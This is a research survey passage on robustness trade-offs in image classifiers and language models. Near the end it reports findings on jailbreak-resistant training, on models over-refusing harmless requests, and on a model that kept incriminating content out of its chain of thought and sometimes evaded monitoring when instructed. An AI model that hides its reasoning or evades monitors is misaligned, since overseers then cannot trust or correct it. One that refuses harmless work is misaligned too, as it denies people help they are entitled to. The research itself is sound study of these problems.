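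Researchers should test every version with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack designed to account for the added losses. They should choose loss weights and checkpoints on validation data, then test once on a shift not used in training or tuning. On Waterbirds, for example, they could withhold a new set of backgrounds and attack the images in each of the four groups, so that the results include robust accuracy for the worst group after the shift.

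The explanation score must not be the quantity that training minimises, and should preferably use a different explanation method. Friedrich and colleagues found that a penalty on input gradients looked perfect when they measured it with input gradients, but much less so when they used LIME. Researchers who train a network on Grad-CAM maps should therefore also test it with LIME or by removing regions that people have marked. If the explanations are meant to help people oversee the network, researchers should show them to people who have not seen the true labels and ask which predictions are wrong.

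## Architecture, data and staged training as remedies

The network and the training data limit how much can be gained by changing the loss or how its gradients are combined, so researchers have also changed the network, the data, and the order in which the network learns its tasks. Each change makes most sense as a remedy for a particular cause of conflict between the three goals, but most trials measured only one or two of them.

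### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked pictures

Clean and attacked pictures can produce activations with different averages and spreads, which causes trouble in batch normalisation layers. These layers keep a network's activations in a steady range. For each channel, a layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations h over a batch of training pictures and outputs

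$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where γ and β are learned numbers. Suppose that a channel has a mean of 0 on clean pictures and 2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a clean activation of 1 then comes out as 0, although it is well above average for a clean picture.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, addressed this with AdvProp. Like the smoothing block that Bhusal and colleagues used to steady saliency maps, AdvProp changes the network's inner layers. Clean images pass through one set of normalisation layers and adversarial images through an auxiliary set, but both share all other layers. Training minimises the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The finished network drops the auxiliary set.

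The researchers trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7, on ImageNet. The table shows the results for B7. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are difficult for networks to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet removes the natural texture from each picture but keeps the shapes. The corruption error is relative to an older network's, and lower is better.

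| Test | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked pictures, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

AdvProp beats ordinary training on all four tests. Separate normalisation explains only part of the gain, because adding adversarial images to training with shared normalisation achieves about half of the improvement on ImageNet-C and more than two thirds of it on Stylized-ImageNet. The attacks were also mild, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255.

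Separate normalisation layers matter more in some other networks. Training a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which separates those layers, raised it by 0.4. Xie and colleagues suggest that powerful networks learn to represent both kinds of image in a similar way. When they passed clean images through the auxiliary layers, which are trained on adversarial images, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in EfficientNet-B0 but only 1.9 in the larger EfficientNet-B7.

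These results do not show that AdvProp networks withstand attacks, because the paper reports no accuracy under attack. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes AdvProp's aim as better performance on clean images, in contrast to ordinary adversarial training. There is also reason to doubt the networks' robustness, because an attacker would target the finished network, which uses the normalisation layers for clean images, and training never exposed that combination of layers to attacked images. A developer could instead use the auxiliary layers for every image, which gives B7 a clean accuracy of 83.3%, but the robustness of that version is also unknown. Choosing the layers for each image would require an attack detector, which an attacker could try to fool.

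AdvProp therefore improves both clean accuracy and robustness to these particular shifts, but the tests include no swapped backgrounds and no scores for explanations. Each update also takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary one, because a five-step attack needs five gradient computations and training on the clean and attacked batches needs two more. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy fell severely, to 66.8%, when the researchers cut AdvProp to 15 epochs to fit a fixed budget.

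### Worst-case mixtures of ordinary transformations

A gentler way to use worst-case training is to restrict what the attacker can do. AugMix sends a picture through three random chains of simple transformations, then blends the results with the original in random proportions. AugMax, the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keeps the random transformations but searches for the proportions that raise the loss most:

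$$\max_{m,w}\;L\big(f(g(x;m,w)),\,y\big),\qquad 0\le m\le1,\quad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here g produces the blended picture, w sets each chain's share, and m sets the balance between the chains and the original. With three chains, the attacker controls only three free numbers, whereas an l-infinity attacker controls thousands of pixel values and can build fine patterns that no blend of simple transformations would contain.

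AugMax also changes the normalisation. Half of the channels go through two sets of batch normalisation layers, as in AdvProp. The other half go through instance normalisation, which uses each image's own mean and variance. The table compares several training methods for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 48.5% |
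| AugMix | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| AugMix and adversarial | 61.7% | 51.4% |
| AugMax with the new normalisation | 78.5% | 64.0% |

Adding pixel attacks to AugMix lowers accuracy on corrupted pictures by 11 points. Most of this drop comes from lower clean accuracy, since accuracy on corrupted pictures rises slightly as a share of clean accuracy, from 80% to 83%. AugMax avoids the loss, but its advantage over AugMix is small here. That advantage reached 3.5 points in a larger CIFAR-100 network but was only 0.4 points on ImageNet, where AugMax also lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

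The new normalisation accounts for some of AugMax's advantage over AugMix. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Wide ResNet scored 89.0% with AugMix and ordinary normalisation. The new normalisation raised this to 89.7%, and replacing AugMix with AugMax raised it to 90.7%. AugMix with two sets of batch normalisation but no instance normalisation scored 89.1%, so separating the two kinds of image did little without instance normalisation.

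Wang and colleagues also tested a natural shift, using CIFAR10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy was 90.6% with AugMax and 88.9% with both AugMix and ordinary training. The only attack in their main experiments tries ten rotations and translations of each picture and keeps the worst. AugMax raised accuracy under this attack from 54.3% to 63.2%, but the attack does not test resistance to pixel attacks. They did not measure explanations or reliance on backgrounds.

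AugMax takes much less time than adversarial training. An ImageNet epoch took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with adversarial training. On CIFAR, AugMax improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted pictures, at about twice the ordinary training time. On ImageNet, it instead gives a slightly different balance between the two than AugMix does.

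### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

If one network struggles to do two jobs, a developer can use two networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an accurate classifier with a robust one without training either of them further. For each class i, the mixture adds their probabilities:

$$f_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

Here g comes from the accurate classifier and h from the robust one. MixedNUTS rounds g so that the accurate classifier gives probability 1 to its top class and 0 to all others. The robust classifier then determines the label whenever its margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities, is greater than (1 − α)/α. If α were below one half, this threshold would exceed 1 and the accurate classifier would always determine the label.

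The method works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right. In the invented example below, α is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.67. The accurate classifier labels both pictures "goose", which is right for the clean one but wrong for the attacked one.

| Picture | Robust classifier: duck | Robust classifier: goose | Mixture: duck | Mixture: goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture of a goose | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
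| Attacked picture of a duck | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The mixture gets both pictures right. To make such cases more common, MixedNUTS transforms the robust classifier's scores so that small margins shrink and large ones grow. The transformation has three parameters, and a search over 512 combinations takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The slowest step is attacking 1,000 pictures beforehand, which took about one hour on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet.

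On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust network of the time and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. This is a much better trade-off than choosing at random between a robust classifier and an accurate one for each picture. If the robust classifier had 75% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and the accurate one had 90% and 0%, random choice would give 82.5% and 20%. It would gain a similar amount of clean accuracy but lose 20 points of robust accuracy.

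The rounding step could have made weak attacks fail, because small changes to a picture rarely alter a rounded output, leaving an attacker no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack and adaptive attacks designed to bypass the rounding. They also rely on a guarantee that does not depend on the accurate classifier. If the robust classifier keeps the right label with a margin above the threshold for every change within the budget, the mixture also keeps the right label.

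MixedNUTS improves on the best available trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it runs two networks for every prediction. A fair comparison would include a single robust network as large as the two together. Developers can also merge the parameters of several networks into one, as researchers have done with experts for image-text models. Bai and colleagues note, however, that this generally requires networks with the same architecture and starting point.

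Because the accurate classifier's output is rounded, it is constant around almost every picture and its gradient is zero. The input gradient of f_i is therefore α times the gradient of h_i, and a saliency map made from it reflects only the robust classifier. The accurate classifier determined the label for the clean goose, so the map would leave out the evidence behind that label. The map may look clear and stable, as maps from robust networks often do, and still be unfaithful to the system. LIME or removing whole regions would work better, because larger changes to the picture can alter the accurate classifier's choice. A developer could also show a separate map for each classifier and state which one determined the label.

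Bai and colleagues' main results do not cover distribution shift, where the method's central assumption may fail. A robust classifier that relies on backgrounds could be confidently wrong about a water bird on land. Its large margin would then override the accurate classifier, even if that classifier had recognised the bird.

### Adapting first and adding robustness second

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer has labelled pictures from one source, such as product photographs, and unlabelled pictures from the source where the network will be used, such as webcam images. Adversarial training is difficult here because the pictures from the second source have no labels. A common substitute is to train the network to give a clean picture and its attacked copy the same label. The network can do this by giving both pictures the same wrong label, as it can with the second term of TRADES.

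Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, propose a staged procedure called Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training (DART). The first stage adapts a network to the new pictures by any existing method and then freezes it as a teacher T. The second stage trains a student S with the loss

$$(1-H)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),S(\tilde x)\big)+(1-H)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),S(x)\big)+\|E_T(x)-E_S(x)\|_2^2$$

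Here x is a clean image and x̃ is its attacked copy. KL measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's internal features. H is the teacher's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and labels with high uncertainty count for less. The student must match the teacher on both images. Since the teacher stays fixed, the student cannot reduce the loss by changing what it predicts for the clean image.

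DART's teacher carries a record of the first training stage into the second, whereas in the rotation experiments of Kamath and colleagues, the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. Xie and colleagues had a related problem when they trained networks on adversarial images and then on clean ones. Compared with ordinary training, this raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but slightly lowered B3's. They suspected that the second stage partly overwrote useful features.

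The next table gives average results on Office-31, which has 4,110 pictures in 31 classes from three sources. All four versions use the same adaptation method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 88.2% | 35.7% | 12.5% |
| Adaptation with adversarial training | 69.9% | 66.3% | 25.8% |
| Adaptation with a TRADES-style loss | 78.8% | 64.7% | 32.8% |
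| DART | 88.0% | 86.7% | 84.9% |

In the reported results, DART removes almost the whole conflict, but these results may overstate how well it works on new pictures. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same unlabelled pictures, so the student had already been trained on attacked versions of every test picture. Robust accuracy can be far higher on training pictures than on new ones, as the earlier CIFAR-10 results showed. The student's clean accuracy even reached 100% in an experiment where the researchers gave the teacher the true labels of the test pictures.

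Some scores also suggest a fault in the attacks. On Office-Home, a larger dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than clean accuracy for two of the twelve source pairs (67.2% against 66.2% in one case). This should be impossible if both figures describe the same network and images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The results on DomainNet, which has about 600,000 pictures in 345 classes, are less striking and more believable. An earlier method, SRoUDA, trains on attacked pictures with labels that a network has guessed. Across the twenty pairs of sources that the paper tests with AutoAttack, DART averages 38.1% clean and 18.0% robust accuracy, compared with 29.7% and 18.8% for SRoUDA. DART has the better balance, with clean accuracy more than eight points higher and robust accuracy less than one point lower, but it still loses more than half of its accuracy under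 attack.

DART addresses adversarial robustness and one kind of distribution shift, a move to a new image source from which the developer already has unlabelled pictures. It does not test unseen sources or measure explanations. Training requires attacks on the unlabelled pictures and an extra pass through the teacher, but the finished system is a single network. Huang and colleagues state that their theory assumes known attacks.

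### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues studied as a remedy for spurious correlations, separates learning features from deciding how to use them. The developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer to balanced data. For the Waterbirds dataset, balanced data would contain equal numbers of each of the four pairings of bird and background. The smallest group in the training set has 56 pictures, so a balanced subset would have 224. That is very little data for training a deep network, but fitting one layer requires far less.

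The regression theorem of Moayeri and colleagues gives a reason to expect balanced data to help under attack too. Their adversarial loss grows with the ordinary error s and with the norm of the weights. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with the core features, any weight on them increases s and cannot reduce the norm. The best adversarially trained model therefore gives them no weight, whatever the attacker's norm or budget. In the two-feature example, the shared model has a slightly lower loss than the core model under the l2 attack when the correlation is 0.9, but the core model has a much lower loss when the correlation is zero. The conflict in this regression setting thus requires both an attack and a spurious correlation in the training data, so removing the correlation ends it.

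Retraining only the last layer of a deep network on balanced data is a weaker remedy, because the earlier layers have already learned from unbalanced data. A new last layer cannot restore features of the bird that adversarial training has removed. Last-layer retraining could therefore help explain the larger background gaps that Moayeri and colleagues found on Waterbirds. If a last layer fitted to balanced pictures closes the gap, the network still had usable features of the bird; otherwise, it has probably lost them.

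Retraining the last layer can also affect robustness to attacks, because the new layer may give more weight to features that an attacker can still change, even if the rest of the network came from adversarial training. Robust accuracy therefore needs measuring again, ideally in every group. The good transfer results of Salman and colleagues are clean accuracies, so they do not show whether robustness survives retraining.

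Extracting each picture's features once and fitting a linear layer to them takes very little compute. Fitting the layer to attacked pictures takes more, because the attack has to compute gradients through the whole network. Finding the balanced set of pictures may be the greater burden, since the developer has to know each picture's group.

### Unlabelled data

Extra examples can raise the error on clean pictures if they determine some of a model's coefficients but not others, as Raghunathan and colleagues showed. Their paper also analyses and tests robust self-training, a remedy from earlier work that uses unlabelled data to show which changes to the model would matter. For linear regression, it chooses the coefficients θ by solving

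$$\min_\theta\;(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})^{T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})$$

subject to fitting all the labelled and added examples. Here θ_std is the ordinary model and Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction, which unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate. The new model must fit the added examples while changing the predictions on typical inputs as little as possible.

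In the earlier example, the true coefficients were 1 and 0, and one added data point showed that they sum to 1. Suppose that clean inputs have a variance of 0.01 along the first coefficient and 1 along the second.

| Method | Coefficients | Error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the added example | (0, 0) | 0.0100 |
| Smallest coefficients that fit the added example | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2525 |
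| Robust self-training | (0.990, 0.010) | 0.0001 |

With the unlabelled inputs, the learner puts almost all of the change on the first coefficient, where an error does little harm, and ends up close to the truth.

For deep networks, the procedure uses an ordinary network to label the extra pictures, then adversarially trains a new network on all the pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over adversarial training without the extra pictures, which supports the view that a shortage of data caused part of the conflict. DART also uses an ordinary network to supply labels, but here the unlabelled pictures come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the first network relies on the surrounding water to recognise ducks, its labels for unusual pictures will repeat that mistake.

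### Larger networks and generated pictures

An image generator can supply far more training pictures than anyone has collected. Together, generated pictures and larger networks have substantially improved both clean and robust accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a large Wide ResNet trained with generated pictures beat a smaller one trained with TRADES by about 8 points of clean accuracy and 18 points of robust accuracy.

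Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this can continue. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

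The quality of generated training images affects how best to divide computation between a larger network and more images. For one good generator, the best network size grew as the 0.56 power of the computing budget and the best dataset size as the 0.43 power. With 100 times the computation, the best network is therefore about 13 times as large and the best dataset about 7 times as large. For the poorest generator, the figures are about 29 and 3.5, because adding poor images helps less.

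These estimates helped Bartoldson and colleagues match the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their best network, which sorts small images into ten classes, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, three percentage points above the leading entry on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. It trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the paper's rule for estimating training computation, that is at least a fortieth of the amount used to train Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

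In that 2024 comparison, the best ordinary networks had nearly 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 26 points above the robust accuracy achieved. Under the fitted formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind then in use. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the networks that were trained, and a better training method or architecture would change them.

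Part of the 26-point gap may come from attacked images whose labels are no longer correct. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer look like their original class. If so, these images account for about 10 points of the gap, leaving about 16. The study was small, so these figures are approximate.

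This is compatible with the finding that CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budget, because that finding concerns only existing pictures. An attack can create a new picture that is close to a photograph of a horse but looks to people like something else. The nearest-class rule would label it "horse" and count as robust, although people would disagree with the label. Perfect robust accuracy at this budget may therefore be the wrong target.

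Greater scale does not necessarily improve robustness to distribution shift or interpretability. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on shifted images closely tracks robust accuracy on the original images. If the linear trend through their two Wide ResNets continued, a network with 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have about 47% on shifted images, and one with 90% would have about 58%. Larger networks can also represent more internal features, which might make training less likely to discard those that matter when backgrounds change. The scaling study measured neither background reliance nor explanations, so it supports greater scale as a remedy only for the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

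## Evidence from large pretrained models

Developers usually make large models robust through a form of transfer learning, in which they pretrain a model on a huge, general collection of images or text and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. Most of the model's abilities come from pretraining, and fine-tuning for robustness can damage those that the fine-tuning data do not cover. Clean accuracy on the fine-tuning task therefore measures only part of what the model loses, and developers also have to test it on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

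### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with text. Its image encoder f and text encoder g each turn their input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To classify a picture x, CLIP compares its embedding with the embedding of a sentence t_c for each class, such as "This is a photo of a duck":

$$z_c(x)=\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big)$$

The model assigns the label with the highest score. A developer can add a class by writing a sentence, without collecting labelled pictures of it. Zero-shot accuracy is the model's accuracy on a dataset without training on that dataset's labelled pictures.

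In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a large version of CLIP on ImageNet and thirteen other datasets, including car models, flowers, satellite images and sketches. It classified 74.9% of the ImageNet pictures correctly and averaged 73.1% on the other datasets. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 2/255, both figures fell to 0.0%.

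They compared two established remedies, both of which fine-tune the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA uses the class labels and trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the right sentence. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give each attacked picture the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one:

$$\text{TeCoA: }\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\text{CE}}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{FARE: }\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

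L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. TeCoA's loss does not measure performance on car models or satellite images, so the encoder can get worse at recognising them. FARE trains the encoder to match its original embeddings, which preserves more of its general ability but also its errors.

With a budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%, but accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models and from 62.6% to 26.1% on satellite images. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed these losses. Some of the loss may come from training on ImageNet labels rather than from the attacks. Fine-tuning on clean ImageNet pictures would separate the two causes, but the comparison doesn't include it. The attacks do explain part of the loss, because doubling TeCoA's budget lowered the average over the thirteen datasets by another 5.8 points.

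### Merging two robust experts

Nguyen and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called CARE. It trains two copies of the image encoder, an alignment expert based on TeCoA and an invariance expert based on FARE. Each minimises its own adversarial loss plus a term that rewards agreement with the other on clean pictures:

$$L_{\text{align}}=L_{\text{TeCoA}}-\cos\big(f_{\text{align}}(x),f_{\text{inv}}(x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{inv}}=L_{\text{FARE}}-\cos\big(z_{\text{inv}}(x),z_{\text{align}}(x)\big)$$

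The alignment expert thus copies the invariance expert's embeddings, while the invariance expert copies the alignment expert's class scores. After every step, the method updates a third network, which takes no gradient steps of its own:

$$\theta_{\text{CARE}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{CARE}}+0.001\cdot\tfrac12\big(\theta_{\text{align}}+\theta_{\text{inv}}\big)$$

This is a moving average in which the influence of old weights halves about every 700 steps. Only the averaged network remains after training, so predictions take no more compute than without averaging.

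Training separate experts avoids summing gradients that may conflict, but averaging the experts' weights works only if those weights stay close. Nguyen and colleagues show that, when the experts differ slightly, the agreement terms pull their weights together. These terms reduce only the differences that change the outputs on clean images, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay close.

The table gives accuracy for the large CLIP model. Each test uses the same attack budget as training, and the original CLIP scores zero under both budgets.

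| Network | Budget | ImageNet, clean | Thirteen datasets, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Thirteen datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| CARE | 2/255 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 48.1% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
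| CARE | 4/255 | 78.1% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 34.5% |

At the larger budget, CARE beats both competing methods in every column. At the smaller budget, FARE's clean accuracy on the thirteen datasets is 3.4 points higher than CARE's, so neither method is always better. CARE scores about ten points below the original CLIP on those datasets at both budgets.

Accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 images per dataset. The sampling error on ImageNet is therefore about 1.6 points, so CARE's 2.8-point lead there is modest evidence of an advantage. The averages over thirteen datasets have less sampling error, but one dataset distorts them. On a two-class set of medical images, FARE with the larger budget scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, as a network would if it gave every image the same label. Without that dataset, CARE's average lead over FARE under attack grows from 2.1 to 3.5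 points.

Copying from each other helped the invariance expert more than the alignment expert. At the larger budget, the invariance expert did better than FARE on every average. The alignment expert did better than TeCoA on ImageNet, but its clean accuracy on the thirteen datasets fell from 54.2% to 50.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The averaged network had higher clean accuracy than either expert, on ImageNet and elsewhere. Averaging a single network's weights over the course of training can also improve it, but the paper doesn't report results for TeCoA or FARE with this kind of averaging. CARE also trained for 83 hours, compared with 48 for TeCoA and 50 for FARE.

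In a smaller CLIP model trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, CARE reached 25.4% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, while a text-guided method called TGA reached 28.8%. CARE still had the best average on the other datasets, at 25.6% under attack. Whether CARE leads on every measure may therefore depend on the size or design of the network.

Two of the thirteen datasets keep ImageNet classes but replace ordinary photographs with other kinds of images. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, CARE with the larger budget had an accuracy of 82.2% on clean images and 46.7% under attack, compared with 87.9% and 0.0% for the original CLIP. On sketches, its clean accuracy was 60.3%, slightly above CLIP's 59.6%. This is direct evidence that one network can be robust to both attacks and a change of style, but the tests do not swap backgrounds.

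Damage to the image encoder also affects larger systems that use it. Nguyen and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 55.8% with the original CLIP, 48.0% with FARE and 45.0% with CARE. Under attacks of 4/255, it was 0.0%, 20.7% and 23.0%, respectively. Choosing CARE over FARE again improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

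### Other ways to protect general abilities

Several newer methods are also meant to limit what CLIP loses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) trains the new model so that its predictions on attacked images match the frozen original's predictions on clean ones, which makes the original a teacher, much as in DART. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes on web images with the kind of loss used to pretrain CLIP, and adds penalties for moving away from the original model. In that paper's tests on fourteen datasets, FARE's clean accuracy averaged 59.5%, only 2.6 points below CLIP's.

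*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces short class sentences with richer descriptions. Among methods fine-tuned on ImageNet, PMG-AFT was the most robust in zero-shot tests, but one version of the new method had comparable robustness and 8.7 points higher clean accuracy. Among methods fine-tuned on a small subset of ImageNet, FARE had the highest clean accuracy but was about 17 points less robust than another version of the new method.

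*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE, and better results than earlier methods on both clean and attacked images at larger budgets. These gains cannot be added or ranked across papers because the datasets, networks and budgets differ.

### Adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. Adversarial training could in principle search for the most effective jailbreak at every training step, but text is discrete, so searching through possible prompts is slow.

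Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the pieces of a prompt. Numbers can change gradually, so the gradient methods used on images apply. In simplified form, their method, CAT, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid e(x)+\delta\big)\Big]+c\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

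Here x is a harmful request, e(x) is its embeddings, y is a safe reply, u is an ordinary prompt and v is a good answer. The first term trains the model to reply safely despite the perturbation. The second, the utility loss, is meant to keep the model useful, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the first term alone. Xhonneux and Günnemann found that robustness to altered embeddings can carry over to attacks made of real text. They also introduced a variant, CAPO, that needs no utility data.

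Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the network. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) found that LAT resisted attacks well but had a utility score of only 0.13 on the Llama 2 model. CAT resisted attacks reasonably well but also lost significant utility. LAT used 150,000 benign examples and CAT used 200,000, so a large amount of ordinary data did not prevent the drop in utility. A utility term in the training loss protects performance on the kinds of prompt in its data, but answers to unfamiliar prompts can still get worse. The paper proposes a competing method, so independent tests would be useful.

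The competing method applies latent perturbations while training the model on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mention specific harms. It has one version that balances robustness and utility and another that favours robustness, so the trade-off remains.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training often causes over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, report that defences against jailbreaks often cause it. They trace the problem to internal representations that do not separate these harmless requests from malicious ones.

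*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation similar to the account of spurious features in image classifiers. Harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse requests that contain them. If many harmful requests in a training set begin with "Write a story in which", for example, the harmful content is the core feature and the opening phrase is a spurious one. Harmless requests for stories are then like the water birds on land, a group that the training data barely cover. Xue and colleagues also use a similar remedy, taking these triggers into account when they fine-tune the model.

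At least some over-refusal arises after the model has processed the request, from how it uses the information it has. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its likely next words. On average across five benchmarks, adjusting the choice of words without retraining reduced refusals of harmless look-alikes by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. Such a selective change would be hard to achieve if the models had no information that distinguished the two kinds of request. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats over-refusal as a gradient conflict and makes updates against it orthogonal to the gradient for refusing harmful requests.

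*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). With so few models, a correlation would need a size of about 0.43 to reach the usual significance threshold. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models complied with almost no harmful requests. One model declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". A high rate of over-refusal is therefore not a sign that a model is safe. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the audit doesn't show whether extra safety training changes over-refusal.

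OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. If OpenAI's measurements are right, Sol had not reached the best possible trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement, because the two models differ in more than their safety training.

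### Readable reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that the text may become less useful as evidence once training rewards it, because a model can learn to write what scores well. That analysis did not find that accidental grading had damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed.

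In September 2026, OpenAI stated that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

Later that month, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the guidelines, the company says that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Neither statement shows that grading caused the change in Astra, or that hiding the reasoning from graders would have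 prevented it.

Other parts of training can also affect how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied this indirectly by measuring how well a model reasons without writing its steps and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

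### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

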